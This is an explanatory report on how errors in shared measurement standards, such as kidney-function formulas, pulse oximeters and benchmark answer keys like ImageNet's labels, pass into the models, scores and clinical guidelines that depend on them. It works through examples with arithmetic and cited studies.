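# How a flawed shared measurement standard affects every model built on it

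## What a shared measurement standard is and how models come to depend on one

A shared measurement standard is a measure, a set of labels or a scoring rule that many separate models, datasets or evaluations rely on. For example, hospitals across a country may all use one formula to estimate kidney function from a blood test, and unconnected research groups may all score their image classifiers against the same labeled photographs. This report calls anything that uses such a standard a dependent, including a model, a dataset, a score, a decision threshold or a line in a patient's record. A dependent may use the standard directly or through another dependent. In the second case, the people who run it may not know that it relies on the standard.

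Sometimes a standard turns out to be wrong, or the body that maintains it issues a new version. The models that depend on it are then out of date too, usually without any visible sign. For example, a heart-risk score from last year looks the same after the formula behind one of its inputs has changed.

### The quantity, the measure and the reference method

People often care about a quantity they cannot observe directly, so they work with a measure that stands in for it. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought this distinction from the social sciences into computing and argued that many of the harms blamed on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between the quantity and its measure. Even measuring height requires someone to decide whether shoes and hair count, and whether standing height is the right quantity for a person who uses a wheelchair.

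Kidney function is judged by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Doctors seldom measure GFR directly and instead estimate it from the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, in a blood sample. A formula combines that level with the patient's age and sex to give an estimated GFR, or eGFR. Creatinine also depends on how much muscle a person has, which can make the estimate wrong. A bodybuilder produces more creatinine and a person with wasted muscles produces less, however well their kidneys work.

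Clinic staff can measure GFR more accurately by injecting a substance that the kidneys clear, such as iohexol, and taking blood samples over several hours to see how fast it disappears. KDIGO (2024), the international body that writes guidelines on kidney disease, treats this measured GFR as the gold standard. It is a reference method, which means people use it to check the everyday measure of the same quantity because it is more accurate, though usually more expensive. The JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, similarly defines a reference procedure by its fitness for judging the results of other procedures.

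For any one person, the formula's estimate can be far from the reference measurement. According to KDIGO, at best 90% of estimates fall within 30% of the measured value. For someone with a measured GFR of 60 (in milliliters per minute, adjusted for body size), that range runs from 42 to 78 and includes parts of three of KDIGO's six categories of kidney function. At least one estimate in ten falls outside that 30% margin. Repeat reference measurements on the same person also vary, by about 6.7% in one comparison, against roughly 5% for the estimates. The formula was more consistent in that comparison but is still less accurate, because it gives a person with unusual muscle mass much the same wrong number every time.

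Blood oxygen is a second example. The quantity of interest is the share of hemoglobin in arterial blood that carries oxygen. The reference method is to draw blood from an artery with a needle and analyze it in a laboratory. The everyday measure is the pulse oximeter, which clips onto a fingertip and estimates oxygen with beams of light, according to *Pulse Oximeter Basics* from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Lee and Patel, in *Pulse Oximeters*, a set of FDA slides, call the finger reading a surrogate. Cold fingers, poor circulation, nail polish and skin pigmentation can affect that reading.

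### Labels, answer keys and benchmarks

In machine learning, the shared standard is often a file of answers. A label is the recorded answer for one example, such as "7" for a picture of a handwritten digit or "kidney disease" for a patient. Developers use labels to train or score models. A test's answer key is the full set of labels used to mark responses right or wrong. The reference method for a label is usually a slower, more careful review by experts who have time to check their sources.

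A benchmark is a public test built around such a key. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) say it has four parts: a problem that specifies what the model must predict, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a rule for computing the score, and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small gray images of handwritten digits. The model identifies the digit in each image, and its score is the share it gets right. The best methods now score about 99.87%.

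Benchmarks, they argue, are measuring instruments, much like intelligence tests. The usual score is an average error over the evaluation examples:

error of model f = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an example, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer, yᵢ is the label, ℓ is the penalty when the two differ, and n is the number of examples. The formula doesn't include the true answer, so a model that answers correctly is penalized when the label is wrong. There is also a gap between the score and what people want to learn from it. Researchers have long read accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, as a sign of progress on image classification in general, but Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that this inference requires assumptions beyond the score itself.

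Benchmarks can also reuse answer keys from older datasets. A derived dataset takes its examples, labels or category list from an earlier one. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, examined seven benchmarks for language models and listed where each gets its answers. One multiple-choice math test takes its correct options from GSM8K, an older set of school word problems. A second multiple-choice test and part of RM-Bench, which tests models that judge other models' responses, use the final answers in MATH, another older collection, to decide what counts as correct. The labels are fixed at release, and later builders copy them along with any errors.

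### Four ways to depend on a standard

A model can use a shared measurement standard as an input, a training target, the measure used for scoring, or a threshold for decisions. One blood test can serve all four purposes. For example, a hypothetical 62-year-old woman has a creatinine result that gives an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) of 58.

**As an input.** Her doctor enters her eGFR of 58 into PREVENT, a set of equations from the American Heart Association that predict the risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years from age, cholesterol, blood pressure, eGFR and a few other facts. eGFR strongly affects the prediction. In *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied one input at a time while holding the others at average levels for a 50-year-old woman. The predicted risk ranged from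 1.7% to 13.8% across the range of eGFR, compared with 1.4% to 8.2% for blood pressure and 1.6% to 2.2% for total cholesterol.

A shared standard can serve as a model's **training target**. Researchers in Singapore built RetiKid, a model that detects kidney disease from photographs of the retina. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings*, a review of such systems, reports that they trained it on more than 25,000 images, with kidney disease defined as an eGFR below 60. In such a study, the woman's photographs would be labeled "kidney disease". The model is not trained on measured filtration rates, so it learns to predict whether the formula will give a result below 60.

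*Detection and Risk Prediction of Diabetes Related Kidney Disease Using Retinal Images*, a review that compares models of this type in people with diabetes, used an eGFR below 60 as its main criterion for who had the disease, because the studies used it widely and routine clinical databases contain it. Protein in the urine shows damage earlier, but the studies recorded it inconsistently. Under this criterion, a model that returned "healthy" for a diabetic patient with an eGFR of 58 would be wrong. RetiKid used the eGFR formula for both training and scoring. That combination deserves suspicion, since a model that has learned the formula's mistakes is scored as correct when it repeats them. RetiKid's score of 0.911 in internal validation (the probability that it ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one) measures agreement with eGFR.

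KDIGO's recommendations use eGFR as a threshold for treatment. According to Guideline Central's *Evaluation and Management of Chronic Kidney Disease*, they call for a statin, alone or with a second cholesterol drug, in adults aged 50 and over whose eGFR is below 60 and who are not on dialysis or living with a transplant. At an eGFR of 60 or above, the matching recommendation applies only to people who have other evidence of chronic kidney disease, such as protein in the urine.

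Now suppose that a new version of the formula turns her 58 into 61, although her kidneys haven't changed. Her heart-risk score moves slightly, because PREVENT uses the number on a continuous scale. The other three uses have a cutoff at 60, so her label flips, a model's prediction of "healthy" is counted as right instead of wrong, and the statin recommendation no longer covers her on eGFR alone.

Treatment guidelines can depend on a model that itself depends on the shared standard. The American Heart Association's *Use of Risk Assessment to Guide Decision-Making for Blood Pressure Management* (2025) sets a PREVENT risk of 7.5% as the point at which doctors should start drugs for stage 1 hypertension, the mildest grade of high blood pressure. Krishnan and colleagues calculate that an otherwise average woman without diabetes reaches that threshold at 67 if her eGFR is 75 and at 61 if it is 45.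 At 62, she would therefore be above the threshold with the lower eGFR and below it with the higher one. A change of formula would normally shift eGFR by much less than 30 points, so a revision should matter mainly for people already close to 7.5%.

Research adds more links to this chain of dependence. *Association of Treadmill Exercise Testing Parameters with PREVENT-Estimated Cardiovascular Risk* relates treadmill results to PREVENT scores, and it states openly that its outcome is a calculated risk rather than a count of heart attacks. The finding depends on creatinine measured in a blood sample, the eGFR calculated from it, and the PREVENT score calculated using that eGFR. The paper calls its kidney formula "the CKD-EPI equation", which could mean the 2009 or the 2021 version. *Redox-Driven Precision Medicine for Life-Course Prevention of Cardiovascular–Kidney–Metabolic Syndrome* notes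 that PREVENT is meant to use a version without a term for race. The 2009 version has one.

### Three kinds of revision

What a revision means for old results depends on what was wrong, if anything was.

The flaw may be in the instrument. Pulse oximeters, for example, differ in accuracy between people with lighter and darker skin, and in January 2025 the FDA proposed new recommendations for testing them. A better sensor can't correct readings already in the record, because nobody can recover the true oxygen level from a stored "94%" alone. An error in a formula is easier to correct, because a hospital that kept the creatinine result, age and sex can recalculate the estimate of kidney function.

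A reasonable test can also have wrong recorded answers. Land and Bikel found a benchmark item on business etiquette in Japan whose preferred response includes the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Evaluators can fix this kind of error by correcting the answer key and rescoring the saved responses, without running the models again.

In the third case, the definition changed, and the earlier readings were not wrong. KDIGO's 2012 guideline set the cutoff for a "low" GFR in children at 60, and the 2024 guideline advises 90, on the grounds that even mild loss in childhood often gets worse. An eGFR of 75 in a ten-year-old is therefore low under the 2024 guideline but not under the 2012 one. PREVENT similarly changed a definition by including heart failure in total cardiovascular disease, so its headline risk is higher than the risk of heart attack and stroke alone. That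 difference comes from the definition, not from a rise in disease or the correction of an old mistake.

Real revisions can mix these kinds. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms* (2024) describes how the 2021 kidney formula dropped a term that had raised estimates for Black patients, and so moved some of them into more severe stages of disease. Concern about racial bias prompted the change, and the new formula has errors of its own.

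### Why people share standards, and what they risk

The first reason to share a standard is that it makes results comparable. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* applied three formulas to the same 9,361 participants in an American blood-pressure trial and found kidney disease in 37%, 35.3% or 46.4% of them, depending on the formula. Two hospitals using different formulas could therefore report a large difference in disease rates where none exists. To avoid this, KDIGO advises laboratories to use one equation across as large a region as possible.

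Machine learning arrived at the same idea through its funders. In the late 1980s, after years of unkept promises, the US defense research agency DARPA had no agreed way to tell whether the field was advancing. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, it adopted what became the Common Task Framework, which combined a concrete problem, public data for building models, and evaluation on data the models had not seen. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) finds problems that such a framework helps prevent in the literature on machine learning for science and engineering, which lacks one. These include weak baselines, selective reporting and inconsistent evaluation.

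The other reason is cost. Measuring GFR requires a catheter, an injected marker and hours of staff time, while routine blood panels already include creatinine. Human labeling is also expensive, which is why, according to Land and Bikel, so many benchmarks draw on earlier ones.

Every model that depends on a shared standard can have the same error. Jacobs and Wallach use height to distinguish errors that average out from errors that don't. If someone measures a person's height many times with a sound ruler, the small slips cancel and the average approaches the true height. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, so a larger sample of profiles only gives a more precise wrong answer. The most natural check, comparing two studies or two models, won't reveal this kind of error if both rely on the same formula or answer key, because they can agree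 by being wrong in the same way.

KDIGO accepts that using one equation for a whole region sacrifices some local accuracy, since no equation performs equally well in every population. An eGFR from creatinine and one from cystatin C, a different substance in the blood, will sometimes conflict in the same patient. KDIGO calls this desirable because it reminds doctor and patient that both numbers are estimates.

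## How an error in the measure passes into a model and its scores

What a flawed measure does to a model depends on the kind of error and on where the model uses the measure. It helps to write each reading as a sum of three parts:

reading = true value + offset for the group + random error

The offset is in the same direction for everyone in a group. It can be zero for some groups, or equal for all of them. The random error changes from one reading to the next and averages zero. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) uses both kinds of error to distort the data in a simulation of loan decisions. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) adds a scaling factor for measures whose error grows with the true value. For example, heavier people may understate their weight by more than lighter people do.

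In an invented example, a group of patients has true kidney filtration rates that average 70, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 10. The right daily dose of a drug is 2 mg for each unit of filtration, so a patient at 70 needs 140 mg. Developers know the right dose for each of these patients and train a model to predict it from the patient's measured filtration rate.

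### Random error in an input

Say the measure has no offset, but its random error has a standard deviation of 5. One might expect the errors to cancel over many patients, leaving the model with the correct slope of 2 mg per unit. In fact it learns a slope of 1.6. The errors spread the readings over a wider range than the true values, while the doses stay where they were, so the fitted line is flatter. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) gives the standard factor by which the slope shrinks:

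true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Variance is the standard deviation squared, so the factor here is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8, and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If the model has other inputs, error in this one tends to distort their slopes too.

A more flexible model has the same problem. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, trained a small neural network with over 4,000 parameters on 1,000 examples of the relationship y = 2x, after adding random error to x. The network's predictions shrank toward the average just as those of a straight-line fit did. They kept about 0.9 of the correct range when the true values had three times the spread of the errors, and about half when the two spreads were equal. Penalizing large weights, a common remedy for overfitting, made no difference. More examples and more accurate labels don't help either,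 because the error is in the input. Random error in the output adds scatter but doesn't flatten the slope.

The flatter slope is correct for predicting the dose from a reading, but not from a true rate. Among patients whose reading is 90, more have a reading that is too high than one that is too low, because true rates near 80 are more common than true rates near 100. If both the true rates and the errors follow a bell curve, these patients' true rates average 86, which calls for 172 mg. The model predicts 140 + 1.6 × 20 = 172 mg, so it is right on average for them. But patients whose true rate is 90 need 180 mg, and the model's predictions for them also average 172 mg.

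A check that uses the same noisy measure therefore doesn't reveal the error. Luijken and colleagues simulated models that predict the probability of an illness. When they built and checked a model with equally noisy readings, its predicted risks matched the observed rates. When they checked their single-input model with more precise readings than they had used to build it, it ranked patients better, but its predicted risks were much too close to the average. The ranking score (the same kind as RetiKid's 0.911) rose from 0.66 to between 0.68 and 0.78, depending on the scenario. Less precise readings at the checking stage worsened the ranking and made the predicted risks too extreme.

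A hospital that buys a better sensor can therefore make the risk figures from its existing model less accurate. In the dosing example, a patient who reads 90 on the reference method needs 180 mg, but the old model still predicts 172 mg.

Developers can correct the slope if they know how large the errors are. Ting's method treats each true input as an unknown and estimates it along with the network's weights. It works best when the error is less than roughly half the spread of the true values. It needs an estimate of the error in both the input and the output, and developers can estimate the input error by comparing the measurements with those from a reference method.

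### A constant offset

Now replace the random error with a fixed one, so that the measure reads 5 too high for everyone. A patient with a true rate of 60 has a reading of 65. Training takes care of this without anyone noticing. The model learns

dose = 2 × reading − 10

and predicts 120 mg for this patient, which is correct. A scaling error disappears in a similar way, into the slope. Tests that use the same measure find no fault in the predictions, because there is none.

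The harm begins when someone corrects the scale. Without the offset, the patient's reading drops to 60 and the old model predicts 110 mg. Every patient's dose is now 10 mg too low, even though the readings are accurate. Adding 5 to each reading before it enters the model is an easy fix, but the people who run the model must first learn that the scale changed.

Luijken and colleagues tested such a shift by raising the input by a quarter of its true standard deviation after training. The models then systematically overestimated risk. With equally precise readings at both stages, a prediction of 50% corresponded to an actual rate of about 46%. The models' score for ranking patients stayed at 0.70, because adding the same amount to every reading doesn't change their order. An evaluation that reports only how well a model ranks patients would not reveal this error.

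A threshold in a guideline can't adjust for a constant error in the readings, because it isn't trained on them. If readings are 5 units too high, a rule to treat everyone below 60 covers only people whose true rate is below 55.

### An offset that differs between groups

Suppose the measure is accurate for group A and reads 5 too high for group B, while the true rates in the two groups have the same distribution. The right formula is now 2 × reading for group A and 2 × reading − 10 for group B. A model that can't distinguish the groups fits a compromise between the two formulas. If the groups are equally large, the dose is almost 5 mg too low for a typical patient in group A and almost 5 mg too high for one in group B. If group B makes up only a tenth of the training data, the errors become about 1 mg for group A and 9 mg for the smaller group B. In both cases the errors average zero across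 all patients, so a check of the overall average error doesn't reveal them.

The effect at a threshold can be much larger than the size of the offset suggests. If a clinic treats patients whose reading is below 60, a patient in group B with a true rate of 57 has a reading of 62 and gets no treatment, while a patient in group A with the same true rate is treated. If true rates follow a bell curve, about 159 of every 1,000 people in each group are truly below 60. The clinic finds all 159 in group A. In group B, an offset of half a standard deviation means that it finds only the 67 whose true rate is below 55 and misses the other 92, more than half of those who need treatment.

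Requiring a model to treat groups equally doesn't reliably solve the problem of measurement error. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) analyzes decision rules that must satisfy a fairness condition, such as accepting the same share of qualified people from each group. Under such a condition, errors in only the disadvantaged group's features can change the best thresholds for both groups.

A model that is given each person's group can learn a separate constant for each group and so remove the offset. Without that input, it may still remove part of the offset if other inputs, such as address or language, reveal the group. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied self-reported family history of colorectal cancer, a real input that is less reliable for one group. Among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United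 States, 5.9% of Black participants reported a family history, against 8.4% of White participants, although Black participants were slightly more likely to develop the cancer over the next ten years (1.5% against 1.3%). Black participants were also more likely to answer that they didn't know their family history.

A model without race estimated that a reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 26% for everyone. When the researchers added race and let the effect of family history differ by race, the estimate was 80% for White participants and 2% for Black participants. The model without race had predicted too little risk for Black participants and too much for White ones. Adding race brought the predictions for both groups closer to the observed rates and raised the proportion of the higher-risk half who were Black from 66.1% to 74.4%. The overall ranking score rose only slightly,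 from 0.606 to 0.613.

Missing family history is a less uniform error than a fixed offset, since some "no" answers are right and others are wrong. Correcting the measurement may not account for all of the improvement from adding a race term. Zink and colleagues note that differences in screening and access to care probably contribute to the higher cancer rates among Black participants, and the race term captures those differences too. The approach also depends on accurate cancer records, because the model would learn any group-dependent error in them as a difference between the groups.

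### Errors in the training labels

A flawed measure can also supply the labels a model trains on. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) represents a human label as the true label plus an error, much like the reading above. It argues that much of the machine-learning literature treats this error as purely random, whereas research in other fields has found that it often has a structure, with some items harder to label and some annotators less reliable.

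Purely random errors are the easier kind to handle. Suppose every label has two possible values, such as "healthy" and "diseased", and the same chance e of being flipped. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) sets out the classic result that the expected order of the candidate models stays the same as long as e is below one half. Given enough examples, the model that disagrees least with the noisy labels also disagrees least with the true ones. The number of examples needed to guarantee a good choice grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², which means about 1.2 times as many as with error-free labels at an error rate of 5%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. Preference pairs also have two possible labels, so the same arithmetic applies to them if their errors are random.

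A model can learn errors that follow a pattern. Suppose a kidney formula too often labels muscular patients "diseased". If the model's inputs include weight and sex, which partly indicate muscle mass, it can match more labels by predicting disease for muscular people. Training rewards agreement with the labels and provides no way to distinguish a fact about kidneys from an error in the formula.

According to *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025), each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction. Randomly wrong labels push in many directions and largely cancel, so the correct labels still dominate. Consistently wrong labels all push in the same direction, so adding more of them doesn't cancel the error. In a test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, accuracy under heavy mislabeling was 61.65% with random errors and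 33.39% with systematic ones. The model still performed well when the rate of systematic error was low.

Label errors concentrated in a few types of example can do more damage than the same number of errors spread at random. Diochnos describes a learner that sorts examples into types and predicts the most common label within each type. If types making up 10% of the data each have just over half of their labels flipped, slightly more than 5% of all labels change, and the learner is wrong on that entire 10%. With enough data, flipping 5% of all labels at random would leave the most common label of every type unchanged. Diochnos describes a deliberate attack, but a bad instruction to annotators about one type of example could have the same effect.

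### Why more data and more models don't remove a shared error

Developers often split one dataset into training and test portions, so both contain the same systematic errors. As the RetiKid example suggested, a model then gets credit for repeating those errors, while a competing model loses points for judging muscular patients correctly. Developers can't detect the fault from the test score, and may choose the worse model because of it.

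Averaging several models doesn't help with this. Let b be an error that all the models share, and let each model also have an independent random error with standard deviation s. The expected squared error of the average of K models is

b² + s²/K

With b = 5 and s = 10, the typical error (the square root of this sum) is 11.2 for one model, 5.9 for ten and 5.1 for a hundred, and it never falls below 5. More training data has a similar effect, because it reduces the random part and leaves b in place. As with the heights on dating websites, the average becomes more precise but is still wrong. With a hundred models, it typically varies by about 1 around a value 5 away from the truth.

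Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, discuss this problem in datasets that software compiles from published papers. If several papers independently report the same quantity, a single misread digit stands out. But if later papers copy a wrong value from an earlier one, the copies can outnumber the correct measurements and win a majority vote. Training several models and comparing their predictions can reveal unreliable records when the models disagree, but not when a copied error makes the records agree. To catch such errors, the researchers check whether the values obey physical laws and trace where each value came from.

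### What a flawed answer key does to scores

Suppose a benchmark has two possible answers per item and its key is wrong at random on a share e of the items. A model with true accuracy A gets a point in two situations. Either the model and the key are both right, which has probability A(1 − e), or they are both wrong, which has probability (1 − A)e. With only two options, two wrong answers always match. So

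observed accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e = e + (1 − 2e)A

At an error rate of 5%, a perfect model scores 95%. A model that is truly 99% accurate scores 94.1%, and one that is truly 94% accurate scores 89.6%. The gap between the latter two shrinks from 5 points to 4.5, but their order stays the same. This is the relationship behind the result on training labels, which Diochnos states in terms of error rates. Anyone who knows e can also run it backward to estimate the true accuracy:

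A = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

With more than two options, a wrong model matches a wrong key less often. If there are k options and the errors of both the model and the key fall at random among the wrong ones, the second term becomes (1 − A)e/(k − 1). For open-ended questions, it is close to zero.

All of this assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the key. That assumption fails if a model was trained on material from the same source as the key, and the ranking of two models can then reverse. Suppose a test has 1,000 items and the key is wrong on 50 of them. Model A gives the true answer on 940 of the 950 sound items and on all 50 flawed ones. Model B gives the true answer on 920 sound items and 20 flawed ones, and repeats the key's wrong answer on the other 30. Scored against the key, Model A gets 940 and Model B gets 950, although Model A gave 990 true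 answers and Model B gave 940.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers on the 950 sound items | 940 | 920 |
| True answers on the 50 flawed items | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong answers that match the key | 0 | 30 |
| Score under the flawed key | 940 | 950 |
| Score under a corrected key | 990 | 940 |

Model B scores 10 items higher than Model A under the flawed key and 50 items lower under a corrected one. If the key's errors were unrelated to the models' answers, the formula would predict flawed-key scores of about 941 for Model A and 896 for Model B. Model A's actual score is close to its prediction, but Model B's is 54 items above its own because it makes the same mistakes as the key.

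The size of the distortion is easy to calculate for a test with two options:

score = truly correct answers − flawed items + 2 × wrong answers that match the key

Each match counts twice because the model gains a point for a wrong answer where a right answer would have lost it one. Model B's 30 matches are therefore worth 60 items, more than Model A's true lead of 50.

The ranking is certain to be correct if the observed lead is more than twice the number of flawed items, wherever the errors fall. In this test, that means a lead of more than 100 items, or 10 percentage points. The best models on a leaderboard are often much closer than that. For smaller leads, the models' expected scores still put them in the right order if every label has the same chance of being flipped, below one half, and the flips are unrelated to the models' answers. Even then, chance can swap two close models on a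 finite test, and the flips make a swap more likely by narrowing the expected gap between them.

Real labels seldom have equal error rates. Diochnos also describes noise in which the chance of a flip varies between items but stays below one half, since experts find borderline cases harder to label. A perfect model still ranks first in expectation, but the order of two imperfect models can reverse. Suppose one model is wrong on 10% of items, all reliably labeled, and another is wrong on 12%, all with labels that are flipped 40% of the time. On those unreliable items, a correct answer earns 0.6 points on average and a wrong one earns 0.4, so each mistake lowers the total by only 0.2 points. The second model's mistakes therefore lower its score by 2.4 percentage points on average, against 10 for the first, and it ranks higher despite being less accurate. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues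 (2026) similarly warn that flawed items can favor some families of models when they cluster in particular subjects or styles of reasoning.

### Why a search for the highest values finds errors

People often use a dataset or model to look for an extreme, such as the material with the strongest response to an electric field. Bad records do much more harm in these searches, as Manoj and colleagues found in October 2026. They built an artificial "literature" of about 1,300 reported measurements of 400 materials, in which they knew every true value, and generated it ten times. In the main test, they made 15% of the records wrong, with errors such as mistaken units, misread digits and values assigned to the wrong material.

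Among the twenty highest reported values, 89% were errors. Even when only 5% of all records were wrong, errors made up 39% of the top twenty. A wrong unit can multiply a value by ten or a thousand, which puts it far above that of any real material. Anyone who picks the most promising candidates from such a list will mostly pick errors. Checks applied to the data with 15% errors reduced the share of errors in the top twenty to 1%.

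The errors also affected models trained on the data. The usual training method penalizes the square of each prediction error, so one value that is wrong by a factor of a thousand adds as much to the total penalty as about 5,000 correct records. On materials that the model had not seen, the average prediction error was 0.175 decades (one decade is a factor of ten) after training on the raw data, 0.136 after cleaning and 0.132 with error-free data. Taking the median of all reports for each material, a common precaution, only reduced the error to 0.171, because just over half of the materials had only one report.

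Those figures use the true values for the test, which real researchers don't have. Against uncleaned test records, the two models' average errors appeared to be 0.319 and 0.269, and the apparent improvement from cleaning fell from 22% to 16%. The gap between the models grew slightly, from 0.039 to 0.050, but errors in the test data inflated both scores so much that the gap became a smaller share of them. The results also varied three to five times as much between the ten datasets, so a researcher with only one of them could easily misjudge how much cleaning had helped.

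The exact percentages depend on the errors that the researchers chose to add, as they acknowledge. They also checked real data, comparing 112 values that their software had accepted from three papers with values read by hand, and found 30 defective. They call this a stress test because the papers were dense with tables and one was a scan, so a typical modern paper would probably yield fewer errors. Cleaning can also make a model less accurate when there is little to clean. On artificial data with no errors, the checks still flagged 4.5% of the records, and removing those raised the model's average error from 0.132 to 0.139 decades.

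## Tracing the datasets that inherit a standard's errors

Repairing the damage from a flawed standard first requires a list of what depends on it. That list includes copies of the data, as well as later work that may have reused only the category names, a model trained on the data, or the scoring code. Each of these can pass on a different error.

Many datasets inherit errors from ImageNet. Its most widely used version, ImageNet-1k, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and researchers compare models by their accuracy on 50,000 validation images. Several groups have published corrections to the 2012 labels, but most researchers still score models against the originals.

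### What the 2026 re-annotation found

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, published in August 2026, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabeled all 50,000 validation images from scratch. They trained seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, who were not experts in subjects such as snakes or mushrooms. Each annotator worked on a group of related categories, so nobody had to remember all 1,000. Before labeling, the annotators looked through the images in each category and wrote a definition that fitted them, because the official names can mislead. The "tiger cat" category, for example, contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

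Annotators could accept, change or ignore suggestions from two models. One model marked up to five objects in each image with boxes. The other listed the 20 most likely categories, with example photographs.

The team expected earlier studies of ImageNet's faults to let them write reliable guidelines in advance. The first guidelines asked annotators to label every visible object. Annotators then zoomed in and found things like a sock near a fountain, a few dozen pixels wide and recognizable only from its surroundings. The labels depended on how hard each person looked, so the team limited the rule to objects that stand out at first sight. Annotators also asked whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a reflection in a mirror counts, and the team added tags for such cases.

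These changes made a second pass necessary. Annotators revisit their work with suggestions from multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. An earlier trial used difficult images for which the answers of one such model, GPT-4o, differed from the annotators' own. The annotators adopted the model's answer, or added it to theirs, about half the time. The second pass was still under way at publication, but the team expected only minor changes.

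About 12% of the 2012 labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. The share of images with several valid labels, 33.3%, depends more on the guidelines. Earlier relabeling projects put this share between 11% and 21.6%, and Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to the original instruction to label everything.

With the new labels, three multimodal language models gained 5 to 6 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, for example, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. Supervised models, which learn from ImageNet's own training labels, gained at most 1.2 points. The new scoring accepts any valid label, so part of these gains comes from a more lenient rule.

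The supervised models may also have learned some of ImageNet's mistakes. EVA-02, the best of them, is almost 14 points ahead of GPT-5.4 overall. But on the 2,763 images that have one valid label and whose 2012 label was wrong, EVA-02 is right 35.6% of the time and GPT-5.4 46.1%. We would expect this if a model gets credit for repeating wrong labels.

### Copies of the images and copies of the category list

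Some derived datasets reuse ImageNet's photographs along with their labels. ImageNet-C adds distortions such as blur and noise to test whether models still recognize the object. ImageNet-LT makes some categories much rarer than others, and Hard ImageNet focuses on objects that usually appear with misleading clues around them. One photograph of a suspension bridge has the 2012 label "pier", so every blurred version of it has that label too. Maintainers can fix such errors fairly easily by looking up the original image's new label, but only for validation images, because Volkov and colleagues did not relabel the training set.

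Other derived datasets apply all or part of ImageNet's category list to new images. ImageNetV2 contains 10,000 new images collected by closely following the original procedure. ImageNet-R contains drawings, toys and other renditions, ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, and ObjectNet contains photographs of objects taken under controlled conditions. These images have no corrected labels to look up, so someone has to examine them. The datasets can also inherit faults in the category list. For example, the list has separate categories for "laptop" and "notebook computer", so a model can lose a point for choosing the wrong name for the same machine.

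ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million very small pictures, also used WordNet. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) recounts that its creators withdrew it after two researchers found racist and misogynistic slurs among its labels. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) reports that many images in ImageNet's "people" categories were also labelled with slurs. Researchers only drew attention to this in 2019, about a decade after ImageNet's release. Because WordNet is what links the two cases, a search for shared photographs would not have connected them.

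### Estimating errors from the agreement of two models

Checking every derived dataset by hand would take a long time, so Volkov and colleagues estimated the number of wrong labels with two models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g. The second matches images with short texts, and earlier work had found that the two make largely unrelated mistakes. If both give the same answer and the label differs, the label is suspect. The models sometimes make the same mistake, however, and the estimate has to allow for that. It takes three steps:

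1. On ImageNet, take the images on which the models agree and find how often their shared answer is wrong according to the new labels. Use only categories that the derived dataset also has.
2. On the derived dataset, take the images on which they agree and find how often their answer conflicts with the dataset's own label.
3. Subtract the first rate from the second and multiply by the number of images in step 2.

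For ImageNetV2, the rates are 4.74% and 11.15%, and the models agree on 6,801 images:

(11.15% − 4.74%) × 6,801 ≈ 436 wrong labels

The calculation leaves out the 3,199 images on which the models disagree, and Volkov and colleagues call the result a lower bound.

| Derived dataset | Images on which the models agree | Shared answer wrong on ImageNet | Shared answer conflicts with dataset's label | Ratio of the two rates | Estimated wrong labels |
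|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 68% | 4.74% | 11.15% | 2.4 | 436 |
| ImageNet-A | 47% | 2.57% | 14.80% | 5.8 | 433 |
| ImageNet-R | 75% | 2.97% | 4.99% | 1.7 | 456 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 65% | 4.74% | 13.38% | 2.8 | 2,861 |
| ObjectNet | 64% | 5.30% | 8.96% | 1.7 | 436 |
| CounterAnimal | 78% | 1.95% | 4.76% | 2.4 | 293 |

The ratios range from 1.7 to 5.8. They don't establish amplification, although Volkov and colleagues conclude that derived datasets "inherit and amplify" ImageNet's errors. The ImageNet rate uses corrected labels and accepts any valid answer, so it should consist mostly of model mistakes. The derived dataset's rate uses uncorrected labels, so it includes model mistakes, label errors and images where both models named a second valid object. A derived dataset with labels as good as ImageNet's 2012 labels would therefore also show a ratio above 1. A fair test of amplification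 would score ImageNet against its 2012 labels too.

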